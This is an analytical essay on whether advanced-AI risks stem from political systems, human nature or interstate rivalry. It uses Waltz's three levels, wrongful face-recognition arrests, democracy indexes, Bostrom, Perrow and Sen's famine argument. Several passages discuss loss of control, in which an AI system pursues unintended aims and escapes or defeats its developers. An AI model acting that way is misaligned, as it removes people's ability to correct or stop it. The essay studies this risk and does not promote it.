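# Does a society's political system determine the risks of advanced AI, or do they come from human nature?

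## The question, the terms and three levels of explanation

Researchers, officials and companies disagree about where the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) come from and how much they depend on a society's political system. Some think AI is more dangerous when authoritarian governments control it, which would give liberal states a reason to stay ahead of those governments and keep the technology from them. Others think the danger comes from failings that people have everywhere, in which case a lead for one kind of state would add little safety. A third group thinks competition between states causes most of the harm, whoever is ahead. Much of the argument concerns frontier developers, the organisations that build the most capable AI models of their time, but the same dispute arises over simpler systems that police forces already use.

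Face recognition is one of these. In August 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents him, gives his side of the story in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). A sheriff's employee ran grainy surveillance photographs through a face recognition program, which returned Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant worker then picked his picture out of a line-up. Police got a warrant without telling the court that the suspect was reportedly a "regular" at the restaurant, or that a search of number-plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. The prosecutor later dropped the charges, and Dillon is suing.

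Eighteen months earlier, Russian police had detained Alexander Tsvetkov, a hydrologist, at a Moscow airport. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported in *Moscow court releases suspect after AI-induced arrest* that a program had found his photograph 55% identical to the image of a suspect in murders committed about twenty years earlier. His institute confirmed that he had been on business trips in other regions at the time of the killings, but he still spent ten months in detention. On 4 December 2023 a human rights activist raised his case at a meeting with President Putin, and a week later TASS reported that a court had released him under restrictions. NeMoskva (2024), a Russian news site, reported his exoneration the following March.

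The human-nature view holds that AI dangers come mainly from capacities for misuse and error that people share under every political system. Its defenders will notice how similar the two arrests are, since investigators in both countries trusted a machine's uncertain output over contrary evidence. The institutions view holds that political institutions change how likely AI harms are, what form they take or whether anyone corrects them. Its defenders will look at what happened after the arrests. Dillon can take the police to court, while Tsvetkov was released after an activist appealed to the head of state. The rivalry view holds that competition between states, with no authority above them, drives the danger whatever their political systems. It explains little about a wrongful arrest by local police, but it applies to what states build and deploy because they fear one another.

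### Regime type and how researchers score it

Regime type means how a state is ruled, from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. Comparisons between countries usually use one of two indexes. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, collects the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines an electoral component (clean elections, free expression and association) with a liberal one (courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, the rule of law, civil liberties). The report also sorts countries into four regime types.

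| Type | Defining features | Countries, 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus checks on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | Germany, Japan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections with satisfactory freedoms of expression and association | 56 | United States, United Kingdom |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 | Russia, India |
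| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia |

The boundaries between the types are uncertain. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries in a "grey zone" because measurement error could have put them on the wrong side of the line between democracy and autocracy. They also mark the United States and the United Kingdom as possible liberal democracies.

Freedom House (2026), an American organisation, scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions. Ten concern political rights (up to 40 points) and fifteen concern civil liberties (up to 60). The two totals, weighted equally, determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Analysts propose the scores and defend them before staff and outside advisers. Freedom House concedes that this process involves "an element of subjectivity".

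The two indexes currently give different classifications for the United States, where several frontier developers are based. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that the country's score on V-Dem's liberal index fell by 24% in a single year and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy. Freedom House still rates it Free, though its score has fallen by 12 points out of 100 over twenty years, according to Democracy Without Borders. Anyone who writes that AI is safer "in a liberal democracy" and means America therefore needs to specify the index and year.

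A second difficulty is that Freedom House's scores already reflect some abuses of surveillance. Freedom House asks whether people can speak their minds without fear of surveillance or retribution, and whether police make arbitrary arrests. A government that uses face recognition against its critics can therefore lose points for doing so. If a statistician then finds that governments with low scores abuse surveillance more, part of that finding follows from how the scores are calculated.

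Two rougher terms are enough for most purposes. A liberal democracy is a state with contested elections, independent courts, a free press and legal limits on the government. An authoritarian state is one whose rulers face little political competition and few independent checks. A third term is useful because a label for a whole country hides what one agency does. An authoritarian practice is an act of unaccountable surveillance, coercion or information control, and it can occur under any political system. If Dillon's allegations are true, the police came close to an authoritarian practice when they kept evidence from the judge.

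### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person or government causes on purpose with AI, while an accident is unintended harm that results from error, haste or a badly understood system. Both arrests look like accidents, at least in the sense that no one set out to jail the wrong man.

An accident and misuse can occur in the same case. In April 2026 police detained the rock musician Dmitry Galyanskikh at a St Petersburg railway station. Meduza's *St. Petersburg facial recognition system mistakes rock musician for Ukrainian journalist* (2026) relays his account that the system had taken him for Dmytro Gordon, a journalist wanted in Russia. One officer felt his stubble and hair for signs of a disguise before they let him go. The false match was an accident, but a person who regards the hunt for Gordon as political persecution will also see misuse. Technical improvement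 reduces accidents of this sort, but it can make misuse more effective, since a more accurate system would be better at finding Gordon.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. The worry concerns systems that plan and act over long periods with little supervision, not a face recognition program, which has no aims to pursue. Of the three risks, loss of control is the hardest to connect with regime type, because neither the developer nor the government wants it.

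### Waltz's three levels

Political theorists had a similar argument about war long before AI. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), the American scholar Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war by the level of the cause, and called the levels "images". In the first image, wars come from human nature; in the second, from the internal order of states, for example despotic government; and in the third, from the anarchic system of states. *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism* (Clarkson, 2025) explains that "anarchic" here is a technical term, meaning that no overarching authority can enforce anything on the actors in the system.

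Anarchy matters because of the security dilemma. A state arms for its own protection, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, and all end up worse off although none wanted a fight. Clarkson lists four conditions for the dilemma: anarchy, the means to attack, the wish to survive, and uncertainty about what others intend. The list does not include malice or any particular form of government.

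Waltz thought the third image gave the deepest explanation, and he took the argument from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Thomas Hobbes had traced the war of all against all largely to human passions. Rousseau replied with a thought experiment about scattered individuals who want to stay alive and dislike seeing others suffer. They hardly ever meet, so they hardly ever fight. Then a flood or an earthquake crowds them together. Their basic motives have not changed, but now they deal with one another constantly, with no common power over them, and they begin to worry about tomorrow and compete. Because a change in their situation was enough to set off the conflict, the cause cannot lie in their motives alone. Waltz judged Rousseau's account of the origin of war among states to be "in broad outline, the final one". Clarkson adds that anarchy is not enough either, because people must first have become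 anxious about the future, a qualification that Waltz's followers tend to skip.

The human-nature view of AI risk corresponds to the first image, the institutions view to the second and the rivalry view to the third. In an AI version of Rousseau's story, two cautious governments would not want to release an unsafe system, but neither could be sure that the other would wait. There are formal models of such races.

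Waltz's scheme fits AI risk imperfectly in two ways. First, Waltz was explaining wars between states, whereas much of the harm AI does, including wrongful arrests, happens inside one state, where there is an authority that could prevent it. Second, the scheme leaves out the machine. Coker (2018), in *Still 'the human thing'?*, complains that Waltz's idea of human nature dates from 1959, when people assumed that only humans could play chess or fly a plane, and he asks what becomes of war once machines are collaborators rather than tools. If people lose control of an AI system, the dangerous actor is the system itself rather than a person or a government. Human error, weak institutions or a race may explain why somebody built and released the system, but its behaviour after that is a further cause that fits none of Waltz's levels.

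### What "determines" can mean

A political system might determine how much harm AI does, what form the harm takes, or whether anyone corrects it. Correction here means that someone finds the harm after it has begun, admits it, and stops or repairs it. A person can accept any one of these three claims and reject the other two, and much of the disagreement arises because people are addressing different claims.

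The arrests do not settle whether a political system affects the amount of harm. The ACLU knows of 15 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* put the number at nine or more. Such lists depend on lawyers and reporters who look for cases and are free to publish them, so a country with few such people would have a shorter list even if its police made more mistakes. This distortion, called reporting bias, arises when some societies disclose harms more often than others, and it affects nearly every comparison between open and closed societies.

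The form of the harm is better evidence of the political system's influence, though these cases only illustrate it. Dillon's and Tsvetkov's cases both concerned ordinary crime. Galyanskikh's began with a wanted journalist, probably a more common target where rulers treat critics as criminals.

The institutions view has its strongest support in how errors are corrected, but even there the evidence is mixed. A sheriff's office in Louisiana agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, whom police had jailed for nearly a week on a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. But Angela Lipps, the Tennessee grandmother, spent nearly six months behind bars over a bank fraud in North Dakota, although bank records placed her more than 1,200 miles away. American courts can award money afterwards, but they did not get Lipps out quickly, and her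 detention was closer in length to Tsvetkov's ten months than to Reid's week.

A harm can be split into three steps: someone acts dangerously or makes an error, the safeguards fail, and the harm goes uncorrected. In Dillon's case, the error was trusting the match. His lawyers explain that the line-up was a weak safeguard because a false match usually resembles the real suspect, so the witness sees one lookalike among random strangers. The judge, another safeguard, lacked the facts. The human-nature view is mainly about the first step, and the institutions view is mainly about the other two. Rivalry can affect both of the first two steps by making people take more risks and giving them a reason to cut checks that take time.

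Suppose people in each of two societies commit 10 dangerous acts with AI every year. The first society stops 8 of them and suffers 2 harms, while the second stops 5 and suffers 5. All seven harms originate in human conduct, and both totals would fall to zero if people stopped behaving dangerously. Yet the second society suffers two and a half times as many harms as the first, entirely because its safeguards stop fewer acts. So the danger can originate in people while institutions set its level. Because harm here is the number of acts multiplied by the share that safeguards fail to stop, it makes no sense to divide a society's harm into a percentage due to human nature and a percentage due to institutions.

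The real disagreement is about the numbers the example assumes. A defender of the human-nature view may doubt that safeguards differ so much between political systems. A defender of the institutions view may say that the 10 is also wrong, because an unchecked government commits dangerous acts of its own. And if a race with a rival led the first society to drop some checks, so that it stopped 5 acts instead of 8, it would lose its advantage without changing its political system.

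Correction can widen the gap between the two societies. If the first repairs half of its harms and the second repairs a fifth, the first is left with 1 lasting harm and the second with 4, so the second is four times as badly off instead of two and a half times. But correction cannot help with harms that nobody can undo, such as a death or an AI system that has permanently escaped control. For such harms the totals are again 2 and 5, and a political system whose main strength is admitting and repairing its mistakes loses that advantage.

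Suppose further that a single such harm would be ruinous, so that the relevant risk is the chance that at least one act gets through. If safeguards have an 80% chance of stopping each of 10 acts a year, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89% a year. If they have only a 50% chance, it is 99.9%, so the better-protected society is hardly better off. With only one such act a year, however, the figures would be 20% and 50%, and the difference in safeguards would again matter a great deal.

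## The case that the danger lies in human nature

Defenders of the human-nature view argue that AI is dangerous wherever it is used. They note that every society has people who seek power, deceive themselves, obey bad orders and make mistakes, and they say AI increases the harm each of these people can do. They therefore expect dangerous acts with AI to be common under every government, so that even good safeguards will eventually fail to stop one.

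The conclusion also requires that no political system gets rid of ruthless and careless people or reliably keeps them away from AI, a premise that often goes unstated. If a system did keep them away, a country could have as many of them as any other and still be safe. Even with this premise, the argument shows only that some danger exists everywhere, and the danger could still be twice as large in one country as in another.

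Hardly anyone denies that the failings exist, and experiments on honesty and obedience have measured some of them. Writers disagree about which failing matters most, so they recommend very different remedies.

### Malevolent leaders

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) attribute part of the harm caused by Hitler, Stalin and Mao to four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating people for one's own ends without regard to morality), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). Mild forms of these traits are common, and Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for the few people who score very high on at least some of them.

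Such people tend to want power more than others do, and some of their traits may help them get it. With advanced AI, they could do more damage than past dictators. A leader with a taste for extreme risk would be more likely to ignore warning signs in an AI project, making loss of control more likely. A leader who readily makes threats would make conflicts more likely to escalate. In the worst case Althaus and Baumann describe, a dictator has an AI that obeys him perfectly, and his rule becomes permanent because technology has removed even death as a limit on it. This danger would remain even if engineers completely solved the problem of keeping AI under human control.

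The evidence is thin, as Althaus and Baumann admit. Historians cannot test the personalities of dead rulers, and they may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused catastrophes than in leaders who did good. A comparison within one country is more persuasive. Khrushchev and Gorbachev shared Stalin's Marxist-Leninist ideology and ruled the same one-party state, yet they did far less harm. Neither a label such as "closed autocracy" nor human nature in general can explain that difference, since both apply to all three men. Their personalities differed, and perhaps their circumstances did too, since Stalin's successors worked among colleagues who had lived through his terror and were strong enough to remove Khrushchev in 1964.

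Political systems also affect who gains power. Althaus and Baumann think democracies plausibly select more trustworthy leaders, and they list checks and balances among the remedies. They observe that people who shrink from murder and betrayal are at a disadvantage where there is no rule of law. They also consider choosing rulers by lot, which would make rulers exactly as malevolent as the population. If 1% of people are malevolent, a lottery would put a malevolent person in office 1% of the time. A contest that a malevolent person is five times as likely to win as anyone else would raise that figure to 4.8%, while careful screening that made such a person half as likely as anyone else to be chosen would lower it to about 0.5%. The nearly tenfold difference comes from the method of selection, since the population is the same, and this brings an argument that starts from human nature close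 to the institutions view.

### A destructive few and an ordinary many

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a technology that gives destructive power to almost anyone, rather than concentrating it in the hands of a malevolent ruler. He imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Somebody would use it, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred.

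The chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one such person is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of such people in the population. If *p* is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1% for a group of 1,000 specialists, 63% for a million people, and above 99.99% for ten million. The chance rises with the size of the group even though *p* stays the same. If AI gave millions of ordinary users an ability that only a thousand specialists have now, it would raise the risk in this way.

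Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every determined individual or small group, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. Only the range of motives comes from human nature. The other two are a limit on domestic government and the anarchy between states, so the hypothesis draws on all three of Waltz's levels. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

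He doubts that making people better would help much. He estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. Suppose it lets an average person kill at least a million people, and that the true figure is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale of powers of ten between a million and the whole human population. That scale covers about four powers of ten. With half as many attackers, each would have to kill twice as many people to cause the same devastation, and a doubling is only 0.3 of a power of ten. Halving the number of attackers therefore makes a difference only if the true figure falls within a range 0.3 powers of ten wide, which has a probability of about 7.5%.

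Ordinary people could cause devastation. Bostrom also describes an action that saves each person who takes it a small part of their income but ruins civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt enough people. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2% to tempt them, they would avert disaster only if the saving was between 1% and 2%. This version of the argument applies to the most people because it assumes only ordinary self-interest.

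Because motives are so hard to change, Bostrom looks to government for solutions. He considers "preventive policing" to stop the destructive few, and sketches an extreme form in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while AI searches the recordings for suspicious acts. He calculates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global economic output. He deliberately leaves it to others to weigh the objections to such a system.

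One objection, which follows from Althaus and Baumann's work, is that a malevolent ruler who inherited the system could use it to find and crush all opposition. They fear concentrated power, whereas Bostrom's example shows how dangerous dispersed power could become. Both start from the fact that some people are destructive, so that fact alone doesn't settle whether a government should have more or less power over its citizens. That depends on whether rulers or private individuals are the greater threat, which depends partly on how a country chooses its rulers and limits their power.

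### Accidents without bad intentions

Many disasters involve no destructive person. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), explained some of them by two properties of technical systems. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that there is little time to intervene. When a system has both properties, small faults can combine into a disaster before anyone understands what is happening. For example, a valve sticks, a gauge gives a misleading reading, and an operator who responds sensibly to the gauge makes things worse. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

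Extra safety devices do not always help, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. Managers also face a dilemma, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures set in advance, and an organisation can hardly have both. Private companies and state ministries face the same dilemma, under an elected government or a dictatorship. AI may create this dilemma in new places, because a network of AI agents that act on one another's output within seconds would be both complex and tightly coupled.

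Perrow located the cause of accidents in the technical system, not in human character, though defenders of the human-nature view cite him because he expected accidents whoever was in charge. If every developer, official and user of AI were kind, honest and careful, there would be no malevolent dictators and no "apocalyptic residual" of people willing to destroy civilization, but the accidents Perrow described would still happen. His theory therefore supports the claim that some AI risks are independent of the political system, but it doesn't show that they come from human nature. Politics still matters earlier, when people decide whether to build a technology. Perrow thought that societies should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, and that usually takes a political decision.

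### Who makes the argument about AI

Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, attributes the danger of AI to human decisions. "It's not AI that's going to blow us up," he says in GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it*. He expects dangerous outcomes to come from choices by governments and companies, and he concludes that because people have the power, they also have the obligation. GZERO Media, which he also founded, presented the conversation in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI and so has reason to prefer a debate about how people use its products to one about the products themselves. Bremmer's remark doesn't entirely suit Microsoft, though, because he counts companies among the possible culprits. His position only partly supports the human-nature view, because it leaves open whether some governments make worse choices than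 others.

*How States Act (and Feel)* (2025), an essay in the online magazine The Globalist, offers a fuller theory. It describes human beings as "emotional amoral egoists" and extends the description to states, whose leaders act from pride, fear and resentment as well as calculation, citing Napoleon's invasion of Russia as one example. The essay argues that states under such leaders tend to turn every available tool into a weapon and will do the same with AI. It promotes its author's own theory and illustrates it with historical examples rather than testing it, so it shows how the view applies to AI without establishing that the view is correct.

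In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents AI's risks as a common problem and says that all countries, whatever their "social system", should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposes "drawing ideological lines" to obstruct other countries. This position fits the view that the danger lies in human nature, because if the risks are much the same under every political system, it is harder to justify keeping AI from a country over its system. The document itself offers no theory of human nature.

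China also had a material interest in that conclusion. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China a year earlier, and ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* interprets the initiative partly as an attempt to protect China's access to AI and its sovereignty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of those who might misuse AI is also convenient for the government, since it names terrorists, "extreme forces" and international criminal gangs. The ministry also condemns the use of AI to interfere in other countries. It does not mention a government that uses AI against its own critics, and its objection to the "illegal" collection of personal data does not cover collection that a government has made legal.

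These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they do not refute them. American officials and companies that want to stay ahead of China have an equally obvious interest in the opposite conclusion.

### What a constant can explain

Critics of the human-nature view object that if people are much the same everywhere, their nature cannot explain why AI does more harm in one country than in another. Waltz similarly argued that if human nature caused the war of 1914, it must also have caused the peace of 1910. In the earlier example of two societies with the same number of dangerous acts, only the safeguards explained the difference between them.

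Waltz's reasoning can also support the human-nature view. Rolf (2025) points out in *What's wrong with these pictures* that Waltz later reversed it, arguing that the actors in world politics vary too much to explain why war keeps recurring. Rolf considers the two positions contradictory because the actors are constant in one book and vary in the other. But both positions follow the rule that a cause that varies is a poor explanation for an outcome that does not. Applied to AI, this means that if the same harms occur at the same rate in liberal and authoritarian states, the political system is a poor explanation for them. Defenders of the human-nature view can point to the similar arrests of Dillon in Florida and Tsvetkov in Moscow.

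The dispute then depends on whether AI harms are constant across political systems. Two arrests cannot establish that, and reporting bias makes it even harder to find out.

Defenders of this view have a stronger reply for the most extreme risks. If one person with a sufficiently destructive technology could devastate the whole world, it would matter little which country that person lived in. The question would be why such a disaster was likely to happen somewhere, and human nature could explain that even if it is the same everywhere. But this reply assumes that the technology is widely available. As long as only a few organisations can build the most capable AI, the world's risk depends in large part on the safeguards in the countries where they work.

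### Does human nature change with institutions?

The objection about constants assumes that human nature is fixed. In *人工智能与国际关系学* ("AI and the Study of International Relations"), the Peking University scholars Tang and Pang (2025) instead describe it as variable and open to development, which makes people's information environment important to what they become. They warn that AI is now changing that environment and that those in power could use false information to exploit human weaknesses. They also object to theories that reduce people to calculating machines, and their account of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that human nature produces restraint as well as harm. In that account, the world escaped catastrophe partly because individuals at sea and in the air followed their own judgement and humanity.

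Even the essay in The Globalist, which stresses egoism, counts "the systems of governance under which we live" among the influences on behaviour and attributes a person's moral compass mostly to experience. Althaus and Baumann cite evidence that power itself corrupts people. If that is right, a political system that gives one person unchecked power makes that person worse, and some human failings that seemed independent of politics are caused by it.

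Defenders can answer that institutions change how people behave but not what they are capable of. They can also cite Althaus and Baumann, who report that genes account for about 30–50% of the variation in adult personality, and the environment that siblings share for only 5–25%. These figures describe differences among people within the populations studied. If everyone in a study grew up under the same political system, the study could not detect that system's effect on them. The figures therefore do not show whether people raised under another government would on average be more obedient or less honest.

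The distinction between capacity and behaviour is easier to defend, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If people everywhere have a capacity for cruelty that institutions can suppress or encourage, that explains why abuse of AI is possible in every country. How much abuse occurs would then depend largely on the institutions. Defenders who want to show that the danger comes mainly from human nature must also claim that institutions make only a modest difference to conduct.

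### Loss of control without vice

If an AI system escaped its developers' control even though they meant well and worked carefully, the cause would seem to lie in the technology. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues this way, and *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. He argues that permanent control of a superintelligent system would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and no one has ever kept complex software free of bugs. The system would also change its own code, so a proof that today's version is safe might not hold for tomorrow's, and a catastrophic failure would allow no second attempt. Apart from hostile people, who appear only as one of the things the system will encounter, the argument is about software.

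Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, reaches the opposite conclusion on the same podcast. He expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they did with email spam. Koçak and colleagues, who used language models to break down the arguments of many of the podcast's guests, found that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Among the guests studied, disputes over existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, which better knowledge of human character would not settle.

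Defenders of the human-nature view reply that no AI system builds itself. If Yampolskiy is right and a company goes ahead anyway, its leaders have either ignored the argument or persuaded themselves that it does not apply to them, and self-deception is one of the failings the view starts from. Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of accident. In one, people know the risk and accept it because they fear a rival will go first. In the other, they would go ahead even if everyone cooperated, because they sincerely but wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the dangers. The second kind is an honest mistake, so motives matter only in the first, where rivalry explains them better than vice does.

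The human-nature view should include only mistakes that people could have avoided, such as those caused by haste or wishful thinking. If it also included failures to foresee what nobody could have foreseen, every accident with any technology would confirm it and no evidence could count against it. The narrower view covers much of the risk from careless development, but not the accidents Perrow describes or a system that would defeat even careful developers.

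### Responsibility and excuses

If the danger comes from human nature, no government can treat its political system as proof that its AI is safe. A democracy has as much reason as a dictatorship to ask who has access to a dangerous model and who checks the people in charge of it. This also weakens the case for a policy that only keeps AI from rival states, since a destructive individual or reckless executive may be in the country that adopts it.

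The same reasoning can become an excuse. An official who blames "human error" for a wrongful arrest implies that only one employee's judgement was at fault. Yet in Dillon's case, better rules could have prevented both the weak line-up and the alleged withholding of evidence from the judge. Perrow similarly complained that blaming industrial accidents on "operator error" often protected the managers and designers who had created the conditions for the error. A government accused of using AI for repression can likewise reply that every country misuses technology. That may be true, but it leaves out how often the misuse happens and whether its victims can do anything about it.

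These excuses don't follow from the premises. A fault that people everywhere share is predictable, so those who run an institution are responsible for preparing for it. James Madison drew that conclusion in 1788, when he defended the separation of powers in the proposed American constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and because the people who govern are not angels either, he wanted them to be able to check one another.

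## The case that political institutions shape the danger

The institutions view also begins with Madison's argument. Its defenders think institutions can protect people from AI in several ways. A free press and independent courts can expose errors that the people responsible would rather hide. Elections give leaders a reason to prevent harms that voters would blame on them. When power is divided, a legislature or a judge can block a bad decision before anyone carries it out. Open debate can also change what people want, leading them to reject practices they once accepted.

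Each of these protections works better against some dangers than others. Elections, for example, protect poorly against small chances of disaster. Suppose a president lets a company release an AI system that has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe during his term and will otherwise make the country richer. In 19 cases out of 20, voters will reward him, no matter how reckless the decision was. In the remaining case, they can punish him only after the catastrophe.

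Divided power is a good defence against dangerous projects that a government starts. If three bodies must each approve a project, and each wrongly approves 30% of the time, all three will approve it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), provided they judge independently, which they might not do if they rely on the same advisers or fear the same rival. But requiring several bodies to agree also makes it harder to stop something already under way. Suppose private companies are building something dangerous and the same three bodies must all pass a law to stop them. If each makes the right choice 70% of the time, the law passes only 34% of the time (0.7³), whereas a single ruler with the same judgement would stop the companies 70% of the time. Much of the disagreement about AI and democracy depends on whether the greater danger is what a government might do or what it might fail to stop.

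### Sen's argument about famine

The best-known argument that democracy protects people concerns famine. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen observes that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Famines kill the poor, who can no longer afford food, so a government can prevent most of the deaths by giving them paid work. Prevention is fairly easy if a government tries, and Sen thinks that one facing elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers has little choice but to try.

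Sen's main comparison is between China and India. Nearly 30 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1958–61, while the government kept its disastrous policies for three years. No opposition party, free newspaper or multiparty election challenged them. India's economy did worse in many ways, and the country had suffered famines until the end of British rule, including one in 1943 that Sen witnessed as a child. He writes that famines disappeared there after independence.

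Information and incentives both matter, because a government can fail to relieve hunger through ignorance or indifference. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) distinguishes two functions of the press, which are informing the government and the opposition about food shortages and putting pressure on those in power. He agrees with much of Sen's argument but denies that press freedom and elections are enough to prevent famine. His main example is the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar, where one survey found that people in the worst-hit areas were living on about 1,450 calories a day.

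Registered deaths in Bihar were above normal by 1 per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 per thousand in 1967, as Plümper and Neumayer (2007) report in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*. In a population of about 50 million, that would be about 225,000 extra deaths, although demographers dispute the quality of the records. The politics of the famine also fit Sen's account poorly. The state government refused to declare a famine because an election was approaching, and the central government, which considered the state's leaders incompetent, at first refused to help. The state declared a famine only after voters removed that government and a new one took office. Most of the grain that eventually came was from the United States.

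Plümper and Neumayer argue that such delays occur because relief can lose a government support. Relief costs money, which the government must take from people who are not hungry, through taxes or higher food prices. In their theory, a government that wants to keep its supporters will act only if it would lose more support by doing nothing, so it may not act if the hungry are few or politically unimportant. This applies to both democracies and autocracies, but an autocrat needs the support of fewer people and can feed only them. In North Korea in the 1990s, much of the foreign food aid went to officials and soldiers. Plümper and Neumayer therefore expected democracies to have some famine deaths but fewer than autocracies, and they found support for this in data from 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000.

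Sudan's experience also suggests that the hungry need political influence. The country had competitive elections and a free press in 1986–89, when a severe famine struck the south, but Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that southerners had too few seats in the national assembly and that the press largely ignored them. Malawi's 2002 famine shows that political incentives cannot make up for a lack of means. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, found that it happened despite a free press and a government that paid close attention to food. He attributes it mainly to worsening relations with the foreign donors on whom the weak government depended.

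Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* defends Sen's claim by arguing that most African countries are still consolidating their democracies. That may be true, but if critics' examples stop counting as democracies once they have a famine, no evidence could refute the claim. The claim that famines are rarer in freer countries avoids this problem, and the data support it. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), famine specialist Alex de Waal compared famines with V-Dem's scores for freedom of expression. He found that very few struck countries that scored above their regional average, and that most of the exceptions involved collapsed or incapable states or the targeting of a minority. War could explain part of this pattern, since it tends to bring both censorship and hunger.

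The gap in death rates also supports Sen. The lowest estimate of China's death toll that Myhrvold-Hanssen cites is 16.5 million, in a population of roughly 650 million. Even if the famine caused every registered extra death in Bihar, the share of people who died was between five and ten times as large in China, although the Chinese figure covers the whole country and Bihar was one of India's worst-hit states. The critics have refuted the claim that democracy prevents all famines, but the evidence still suggests that it prevents the largest ones.

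### From famine to AI

Sen calls famine "in many ways, the easiest case to analyze". It lasts for months, reporters can photograph its victims, and governments know how to stop it. AI harms with these features should respond to the same pressures. If a government AI system wrongly cut off benefits to a million voters, newspapers would find the victims, the opposition would take up their cause, and ministers could restore the payments.

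Wrongful arrests based on face recognition are closer to the Bihar case. They affect few people, and most voters never expect to be among them, so a politician loses little by ignoring the problem. Courts matter more here than elections, because a judge can rule for one person even if the majority ignores them. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of privacy, may also go unreported. Myhrvold-Hanssen points out that Indian newspapers covered famines much better than chronic hunger, which affected far more people, because a situation that never changes is not news.

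Loss of control has almost none of the features that make famine preventable. There might be no victims to report on until it was too late, and nobody has a proven remedy comparable to public employment. A free press could still report smaller failures that came first, and this is probably the best way to extend Sen's argument to the most extreme risks. It would work only if such warnings occur, someone recognises them and there is time to act.

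### Why Amodei wants democracies to lead

*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contains one of the fullest arguments that democracies should lead in AI. Amodei considers AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, which he compares to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His argument for democracies is about what happens if such a system obeys its owner. He treats the danger that it would turn on people as a separate problem.

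An authoritarian government could use advanced AI to read a whole population's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. It could also use AI to tailor propaganda to each citizen over many years and command swarms of armed drones. Amodei also thinks AI would remove a ruler's dependence on human helpers, who sometimes refuse cruel orders. If only one country had such AI, it might be able to dominate others as well.

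He concludes from this danger that democracies must lead in AI, and he gives two further reasons. Each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader's advantage may grow until no one can catch up. And a balance of power between blocs would not be enough, because each authoritarian government could still use AI to repress its own population permanently. He therefore wants democracies to deny the Chinese Communist Party advanced chips, chip-making equipment and data centres, and to use AI to defend themselves and contain authoritarian states.

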